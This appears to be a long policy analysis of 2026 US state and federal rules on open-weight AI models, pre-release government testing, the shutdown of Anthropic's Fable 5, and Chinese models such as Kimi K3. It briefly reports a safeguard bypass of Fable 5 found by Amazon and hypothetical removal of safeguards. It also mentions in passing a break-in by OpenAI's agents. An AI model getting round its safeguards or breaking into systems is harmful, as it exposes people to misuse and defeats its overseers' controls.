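The laws' definitions exclude risks from information that the public can already get from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A company could cite a textbook that already contains the same dangerous instructions, but not a rival's open-weight model that gives the same answer. This limit partly rejects the companies' argument from marginal risk.

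The laws are weaker on hacking. Under the clause on attacks, a cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If criminals used an open-weight model to plan a cyberattack but directed the attack themselves, the developer might not have to report it, however large the damage. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure.

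The licence can also affect what a developer must report. An "unauthorized" modification of the weights that leads to a death is a reportable incident. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 lets users modify the model, so a change that would be reportable under a restrictive licence might not be reportable under a permissive one. The developer would still have to report if the harm met the definition of a catastrophe.

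Companies that lightly fine-tune someone else's frontier model seem to have no duties under these laws. The laws apply to developers that use enough computing power to reach the threshold, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less than that. A cloud company that only hosts another firm's open-weight model also seems to have no duties, because it is not the model's developer.

Hochul had planned for one of these situations in her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She wrote that if an unaffiliated third party had modified a model, the developer's incident report could describe the limits of what the developer knew. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no such clause, but it does let a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

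The best American open-weight models may well fall outside all three laws, which would make these questions theoretical for now. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual estimate Meta would have needed almost 400 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, about 25 times as many as it used for Llama 3.1 405B. Reinforcement learning also counts towards the threshold, though, and Meta could have used a great deal of it.

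### One release under all three laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights in March 2028, when all of these duties are due to be in force. Before it develops the model in New York or Illinois, it must file a statement with that state naming its owners and contacts, and pay a share of the state's costs. It must publish its safety plan, test the model as the plan requires and protect the weights until release. It must publish the report with its test results by release day, but nobody in the three governments has to read the report before the weights can be downloaded.

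The laws require large developers to follow their own plans, so a company's plan could prevent it from releasing a model's weights. For example, a state could fine Meta if it released a model that it still rated "high" under its own framework and the laws covered that model. But a company may change its plan to allow the release, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

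Suppose a stranger removes the model's safeguards and uses its expert-level help to release a chemical weapon, seriously injuring 60 people. The company must tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours of having good reason to believe this happened, and California within 15 days of discovering it. But the company may never find out. If it does, it can take down the download page and warn the hosts it knows about. It cannot cut off the attacker or repair the other copies, and none of the laws requires it to try.

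If the company failed to report, its first fines could reach $1 million in each state. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about that much every three minutes. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could instead have challenged the decision to release the model. The maximum first penalty would have been around $22 million, plus damages, for a model with training compute worth about $225 million (again at $2 per chip-hour). The new laws still let victims sue under ordinary state law, but victims would have to prove that the developer was at fault for something a stranger did.

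### OpenAI and Anthropic in Illinois and Massachusetts

Before SB 315 passed in Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over liability. Fortune (2026) reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was backing a separate bill, SB 3444, which would shield frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people. Anthropic backed a rival bill. This kind of shield would be especially valuable to a company that publishes weights, because people can keep misusing the copies for years after the company stops supporting the model.

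They next disagreed over testing in Massachusetts. A proposal inside a large economic development bill would make developers hire outside evaluators to check their models every four months for catastrophic risks. Anthropic and safety groups support the proposal, while OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to legislators in August that Massachusetts should copy Illinois instead. OpenAI wanted yearly audits of a company's compliance in place of more frequent tests of its models. An amendment in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) also sought to define the safety employees whom the bill would cover. In early September, a committee of both chambers still had to decide whether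 to keep the AI provisions.

Terms.Law (2026) describes two strategies behind this. Anthropic supports a stronger law in each new state, so that the standard keeps rising. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wants states to converge on one standard, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". Both positions fit the companies' interests, since Anthropic markets itself partly on safety and publishes no weights, while OpenAI wants to avoid preparing for a new set of tests in every state.

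Repeated testing would be less useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer could not fix a newly found danger in copies people had already downloaded. The tests could still show whether new fine-tuning methods had made an old model more dangerous, which is hard to predict on release day.

### The campaign for one federal rule

Large technology companies have also asked the federal government to override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of those laws, with support from much of the industry, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed the ban. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No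 President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state laws. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state statute, so a lasting override would almost certainly need Congress.

The most detailed proposal came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Progressives in Trahan's own state, Massachusetts, also objected (Axios, 2026, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*).

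Companies and their executives have also put large sums into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it soon campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own funds for state elections and by early 2026 planned to spend about $65 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports AI safeguards. These figures are early commitments and plans, not final totals from election regulators. The spending also can't explain why the RAISE Act became weaker, because Hochul negotiated those changes in 2025, before most of the money was spent.

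The companies' best argument for preemption is that fifty different laws would be costly to follow. This argument is weak against the three existing laws, which are nearly identical and let developers meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. (Illinois accepts only a federal standard that also includes audits.) The argument would be stronger if Massachusetts and other states each added their own tests. No state currently stops a company from releasing a model, so for open weights, preempting the three laws would mainly remove the published test results, incident reports and audits. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to outlast the November midterm elections, but thinks the new Congress could agree on a federal standard.

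## How did US open-weight models escape federal pre-release testing in 2026?

In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models before release, and left open-weight models out of it. The administration has not published the scheme, so outsiders know its terms only from unnamed people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Eleven days before the White House showed companies the scheme, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies had published a letter against restricting open weights. The letter may have contributed to the exemption, but the administration already had other reasons to exempt open models.

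### Executive Order 14409

President Trump ordered the scheme on 2 June 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former "AI czar", raised concerns. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, describes the signed order as a scaled-back version.

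In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack and to work with developers on designing a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive it early.

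The EU and the three states with frontier laws determine which models are covered starting with training compute, whereas this order starts with what a model can do. A small model could be covered if it is very good at hacking, while a huge one that is bad at it might not be. But the benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model under the order.

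Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as a wait before public release.

The order does not mention open weights, and its procedure would suit open-weight models quite well. A developer could give the model to the government, then to trusted partners, and publish the weights only if nobody found a serious problem. So the exemption came later, while officials were designing the framework.

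Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence for developing, publishing or releasing models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers refused to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks.

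### The government takes a model offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration stopped the sale of a model, even though no law required models to be licensed. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had also given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 11 June Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). This was surprising because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies also called officials.

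The next day the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as an export-control directive that gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

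The government has not published the directive, but its most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip makers about particular customers, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

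Anthropic disputed the danger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that several less capable models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom it shared the report, also thought the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously enough. If Anthropic's tests were right, the government had removed a model for an ability that people could get from other models.

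The shutdown gave businesses a reason to consider running models themselves. If a company had kept an open-weight model on its own servers, no order to the developer could have switched it off. The law firm Steptoe told clients that the obvious lesson was to avoid relying on a single tool or model for anything critical. A second closed model would also meet that need, and Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout. But the government could restrict any American closed model, and a downloaded copy protects against that too.

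Chinese developers took advantage of the shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that one had said frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". In the previous week, the four most-used models on OpenRouter had all come from Chinese companies. But Chinese models had overtaken American ones there before the shutdown, so the ranking doesn't show that customers left Anthropic because of it. Nobody has published a count of those who did.

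OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 two weeks after the directive as a limited preview, at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a wide release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that companies could no longer treat the government's requests as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. I find this persuasive for closed models, since an administration official had said that anything at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the government. For an open-weight model, the threat would work only before release, because export law generally does not control technology that is already public.

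### OpenAI's warnings and the July letter

In mid-July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and officials began to talk about restricting Chinese models. Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models at about the same time. The headline is stronger than what OpenAI said. OpenAI had warned against distillation, but its spokesperson said progress by Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness". The company wanted a national framework that would let the government evaluate new models quickly, but did not explain how open models would fit into it.

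The industry's letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", came out on 24 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the release of Kimi K3 triggered the campaign behind it, although the letter does not name China. Its signatories make three economic arguments. Open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. They increase competition among developers, cloud providers and chip makers. They also let customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

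The letter also has a security argument. If attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability, and outside researchers can find weaknesses in an open model that they might miss in a closed one. The signatories add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. (Whether these safety claims are true is a question for later.)

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of released weights and cannot easily trace or reverse other people's changes. They still argue that the government should not prohibit open weights. A government could respond to these risks without a ban, for example by examining the most capable models for a month before their developers publish them. The signatories take no position on that idea and do not mention the executive order.

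Their requests are also fairly general. They want the government to:

- give start-ups and researchers better access to computing
- invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models
- use targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying, without restricting distillation in general

Several signatories sell computing power, so they would benefit if the government paid for more of it. The word "premature" leaves room for restrictions later. The passage on distillation defends the technique but condemns "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", so OpenAI could sign without giving up its complaint about rivals.

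The first release of the open-weights letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and a16z, but not OpenAI, Google or Amazon. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend. Despite its large stake in Anthropic, Amazon had signed by 28 July, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). PPC Land put the total at 77 in late July. By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) counted more than 270.

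The later signatories range from large companies such as Cisco, Intel, SAP and Siemens to little-known start-ups. Many build products on other companies' models or rent out the computers that run them, so cheaper models would help their businesses. The long list is good evidence that open weights have wide commercial support, but it adds little to the argument about safety.

### Why Anthropic did not sign

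Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Some people accused it of wanting a ban that would protect its business. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on Anthropic's website that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

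Amodei has two main fears. The larger is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether that government publishes its models' weights, since its most dangerous model might be secret. His other fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. He thinks open weights may well be riskier in this respect, because nobody can monitor or withdraw the copies. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using open-weight models wouldn't help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

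Amodei wants tighter controls on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The testing proposal goes further than Trump's order, which makes testing voluntary and covers only hacking. Amodei would also test for biological risks and for whether a model behaves as intended, and he thinks China would have to take part for the tests to work.

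He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customer control, but did not accept that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. He said that tests before release should settle whether open models are too dangerous, and did not claim to know that they are.

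Amodei and the signatories disagreed less than it seemed from the public argument. Both opposed a blanket ban and accepted targeted measures against improper copying. They differed over how dangerous open weights are and whether the government should require testing before release.

### Would testing protect the closed companies?

Sacks, by then an informal adviser to the administration, was among the critics who warned that closer scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. IBM had given the same warning about licensing. In August Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Amodei defended his approach in a rare post on X, and Kahn (2026) pointed out in Fortune that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

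Amodei responds that protecting American companies from competition "has never been my goal". His proposal gives this some support because Anthropic would have to submit its own models, and a company that only wanted to hurt open competitors would have little reason to ask for mandatory tests of its best products. He also welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities.

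Even so, the same tests would affect open and closed models differently. As with California's SB 1047, a developer could cite its filters and monitoring to justify selling a closed model, but not to justify publishing the same weights. Anthropic would gain whatever its motives, but the different treatment would be hard to call simple favouritism because it would follow from a real difference in what open and closed developers can control.

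The charge of self-interest is stronger for limits on distillation, because they would protect the income of any company that sells a leading closed model, even where the copy is no more dangerous than the original. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the cybersecurity concerns behind Anthropic's position credible, but thinks that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers.

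Opponents of testing have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and Meta was about to publish new open models. Such interests are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they can't show which side is right.

### What companies saw on 4 August

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was finished by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August, staff showed the final version to a larger group. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, according to sources in Forlini's (2026) *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Participants could not scan or photograph the document, so they later had to rely on memory.

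Several people briefed on the meetings described the framework's terms to Axios' *Scoop*. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access.

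According to the same sources, the definition excludes open-weight models, and under a separate clause the framework cannot be read as restricting open models once they are public. The exclusion matters more than the clause because, without it, a developer could have put an open-weight model through review before release and still published the weights afterwards. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but readers cannot check the exact wording from either account.

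The wording matters because every model is closed until its developer publishes it. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model the day after the meeting and promised on 10 August to publish its weights. If the definition depends on how a company first sells a model, Muse Spark 1.2 could have been covered if it was capable enough. If it depends on the company's later plans, a developer might avoid the review by promising to publish later. The press reports don't specify which definition applies, though people who have read the framework may know.

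The exemption probably spared few American models, if any. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would be left out anyway, and an official had said in June that no other model posed a national-security threat like the one from Mythos. Including open models would not have brought in the strongest Chinese ones, because their developers had little reason to volunteer. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

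The exemption is harder to justify for future models. The government took Fable offline three days after its launch, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had published the weights. A review before release is therefore more valuable for an open-weight model than for an equally capable closed one. The best defence of the exemption is that open models lag behind closed ones, which should give the government some warning while the lag lasts.

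The framework's secrecy is another problem. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Meta and Nvidia attended, so the secrecy mainly affects smaller developers. They don't need to follow the framework while the exemption lasts, but they would have less time to prepare if it ended.

### The plan to include open models

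The exemption was provisional from the start. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that officials at the same 4 August meeting told companies they were considering adding open-weight models to the testing. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported, citing WIRED, that the White House was preparing to include these models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. The review would still be voluntary. Meta might well agree to it, since Zuckerberg's August essay had offered the government early copies of new models.

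By early December there was no public report that the White House had made this change. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because officials could change an unpublished document without telling anyone outside the companies involved. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Around the same time, sources told Axios, for its *Scoop* on incident reporting, that companies still lacked clear answers about how to define a covered model and who in government would review it.

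### Did the letter cause the exemption?

The signatories published their letter early enough to have influenced the framework, eight days before its deadline and eleven days before the meeting. OpenAI and Google both signed while they also had a private channel to the officials writing the framework. A public letter from so many companies would have made it politically easier to leave open models out.

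But the letter does not ask for an exemption from testing, and the administration already favoured open models. Its 2025 AI Action Plan had left release decisions to developers. Sacks had publicly championed open weights and reportedly objected to the May draft two months before the letter. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of competition from Chinese models. If he is right, officials had their own reason to spare open developers from testing.

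Private lobbying may have mattered more than the letter. Mitchell reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the week before the 4 August meeting. She does not report what they talked about, and Nvidia also had chip exports to discuss.

The letter most likely strengthened a position that powerful people in the administration already held. It could have been decisive if officials were divided, but no public evidence shows that they were.

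Drafts of the framework could resolve much of the uncertainty about what caused the exemption. If the version that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reviewed already excluded open models before 24 July, the letter cannot have caused the exemption. The letter and Huang's meetings would both become much more plausible causes if the exclusion appeared only in the last week of July. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework, but the final text alone would not show when officials added the exclusion.

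## How do Chinese open-weight models change the choices of cloud companies and governments?

Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, and American cloud companies rent them out to customers. In July 2026 US officials threatened to blacklist one Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, after it launched a model close to the best American ones. By early December the US government had not restricted what Americans may do with Chinese weights, but it had made it harder for Chinese developers to get chips. China had drafted export controls of its own.

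### Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu

Alibaba owns China's largest cloud business and uses Qwen to bring it customers. It has published Qwen models in many sizes since 2023, and a developer who outgrows a free one can move to a larger one on Alibaba's cloud. Some of the best versions have been available only there. Qwen3-Max, for example, launched in September 2025 with closed weights and more than a trillion parameters. According to Interconnected, Alibaba hopes to earn revenue this way and to get users accustomed to its platform.

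The free models help Alibaba's competitors too. AWS announced four of them in *Qwen models are now available in Amazon Bedrock*, and their Apache 2.0 licence doesn't entitle Alibaba to a share of what Amazon charges. But sources told Reuters in August 2026 that Alibaba was seeking revenue-sharing agreements with major users of its newest open model.

Tencent and Baidu have been less consistent in releasing open models. Tencent earns most of its money from games, advertising and payments, and has published several Hunyuan models under its own licence. The 2025 licence for Hunyuan-A13B excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea, and requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for separate terms. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead. After DeepSeek's success, Baidu published ERNIE 4.5 under Apache 2.0 in June 2025, but it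 launched the next version as a closed model. Neither company gets a noticeable share of US business spending on open models, most of which goes to Moonshot.

A shortage of chips gives Chinese developers another reason to publish weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that a company without enough hardware to serve its users can let other companies serve them from their own data centres. He doesn't think chip controls fully explain the strategy. Moonshot's history suggests that obscurity also mattered, since its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones.

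### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Muse Spark Open. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token.

According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), independent rankings put Moonshot's K3 between first and third, with first place for building web interfaces and third on the broader Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot said K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models. That seems right, because by late August Artificial Analysis was comparing it with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already selling better models.

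Few customers can run the model themselves. Moonshot has already compressed the weights heavily, to about four and a half bits per parameter, but they still take up 1.56 terabytes. A standard Google Cloud machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips has only 1.44 terabytes of chip memory, so Google Cloud spreads the model over sixteen chips, either on two such machines or, as it recommends, on machines with faster links between the chips. At an illustrative $4 per chip-hour, sixteen chips would cost about $47,000 a month, excluding the staff to maintain them.

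Most businesses will have to rent K3 from a host. Any host above the licence's $20 million revenue threshold needs an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 "for any commercial purpose" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Read literally, the clause means Microsoft would need an agreement even to use K3 for internal coding, whereas an airline of the same size would not. Under earlier Kimi licences, large hosts only had to display the model's name.

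The three big American clouds have limited their involvement with K3. Savage's *Kimi K2 Thinking Now in Microsoft Foundry* (2025) announced that Microsoft was selling an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, directly from Azure. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that Microsoft's customers could get K3 by 30 July, but through Fireworks AI, a smaller hosting company. Microsoft's catalogue page, *FW-Kimi-K3*, calls the service a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems. A bank that chose Azure for its data protection may find that unacceptable.

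Google gave customers templates for running K3 on rented machines, told them to check the licence, and thanked Moonshot for its "close collaboration and partnership". Amazon had added Kimi K2.5 to Bedrock in February, along with models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). But *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026) found in August that customers could not load K3 through Bedrock's import tool, because the tool accepts only certain model designs.

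By then all three companies were negotiating with Moonshot, according to *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post that cites three people familiar with the talks. Moonshot wanted up to 30 per cent of the revenue from K3. If a host charged $3 per million input tokens, it would owe Moonshot as much as $0.90, compared with nothing for a model under the MIT licence. The two sides also had to settle who could see customers' data and how to audit the number of tokens. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* points out that the host would count the tokens that determine how much it owes. The talks were at an early stage, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon declined to comment.

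### What Washington accuses Moonshot of

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of building "a sophisticated internal platform" to distil American models on a large scale, and of switching between ways of accessing them to avoid detection. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) identifies the main alleged target as Claude Fable 5. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell line, which American companies may not sell to Chinese ones.

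Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper, *National Business Daily*, that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disputed the White House's account. Nvidia sells the chips in question, so it is not a neutral party.

The evidence that could settle either point, such as Anthropic's account logs or the purchase records for the servers, is not public. Some public evidence counts against the stronger version of the distillation charge. Fable 5 was on sale from 9 to 12 June and again from the start of July, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of access before it launched K3. Moonshot could have collected useful examples for post-training in that time, but distilling Fable 5 cannot explain the whole of K3, because pre-training a model that large must have begun earlier.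 Moonshot could have distilled older American models over a longer period, and Kratsios accused it of targeting several.

Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that K3's performance could not "be explained away by distillation", a notable concession because OpenAI had complained loudly about distillation. Moonshot's new architecture is real, and anyone can inspect it in the published files. But a developer can both improve its architecture and copy a rival's answers, so Moonshot's reply doesn't rule out distillation.

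The two accusations also differ legally. Distilling Fable would break Anthropic's terms of service, while buying Blackwell servers would break export rules. Renting time on chips in Thailand may not have broken those rules, because Chinese companies could then still use Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them.

### Threats, bills and rules

On the day Kratsios posted, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List is a Commerce Department blacklist. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a listed company, and the government usually refuses. Sanctions also cut off payments and contracts.

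Adding K3's developer to the Entity List would do little to stop Americans from using the model, because downloading it sends nothing to the developer. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025, but Amazon added two Zhipu models to Bedrock thirteen months later. In July 2026, Hugging Face used a third to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

Lawfare describes another proposal that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It would directly affect cloud companies, but not anyone who runs the weights privately.

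Congress has concentrated on what the government buys. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the China FIREWALL Act, a House bill of 1 October that would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them. The Senate's defence bill has a similar ban for the Pentagon that names ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Moonshot. It also covers derivative models, including those made by fine-tuning or distillation. Microsoft built its Fara-7B model on Qwen, so the ban would presumably cover it. A software company with one Pentagon contract might well drop Chinese models from all its products to avoid maintaining two versions.

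| Measure | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry for Moonshot | American goods and technology going to Moonshot | Threatened, not adopted |
| Sanctions on Moonshot | Payments to it and contracts with it | Threatened, not adopted |
| Liability for American hosts | Managed hosting of Chinese models | Proposed, not adopted |
| Federal purchasing bans | Government use, and suppliers' software | Before Congress |
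| Licences for chips in data centres serving Chinese companies | Computing power for training and use | In force since 19 November |
| Entity List entries for Megaspeed and six other companies | Chips that might reach unauthorised users | Published 25 November |

The two measures that took effect both concern chips. The first requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). This cuts off much of those companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. The second adds seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) reports that one of them, Apex, is a subsidiary of Alibaba. The government cited a significant risk that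 the companies would divert chips but did not say that any had done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia, the four large American companies involved, all signed the July letter against premature restrictions on open models. Otherwise they have mostly avoided firm commitments. Microsoft kept offering K3 through Fireworks after the threats, and Google and Amazon held talks with Moonshot but would not discuss them. Nvidia has been funding American alternatives. Besides its own Nemotron models, it has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, a start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October.

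### Why export law reaches published weights poorly

American export law controls what leaves the United States and generally exempts technology that is already public. Moonshot uploaded K3 from China to a public site, so there was no American export to license. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Controlling American open models would not be much easier. Just Security observes that a developer would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded its weights, which would end open access and do little to prevent misuse within the United States.

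To stop Americans from using K3, the government would need to use its powers over transactions with foreign adversaries. These powers are broad, but the law that grants them exempts "information". Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, thinks this exemption may cover downloading the model and considers it unclear whether the courts would allow a ban.

Moonshot's licence strengthens the US government's position. A host that signs an agreement and pays Moonshot a share of its revenue is plainly doing business with a Chinese company, so Commerce could try to block the transaction and Treasury could sanction Moonshot. Interconnected made this argument on the day the weights came out. Washington could more easily stop Microsoft from paying for K3 than from running DeepSeek-R1, whose MIT licence requires no payment or contract. A cautious cloud company therefore has a legal reason,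 as well as a financial one, to prefer models with licences like R1's.

Chips remain the strongest point of control because they are physical and Nvidia designs most of the good ones. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses foreign data centres entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Hosting is another point of control, at least for very large models. Blocking American hosts from offering K3 would take it away from most American businesses, though its weights would stay online.

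Governments can also control unpublished weights. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June worked within hours, though lawyers have questioned whether access to a hosted model is an export, as the order claimed.

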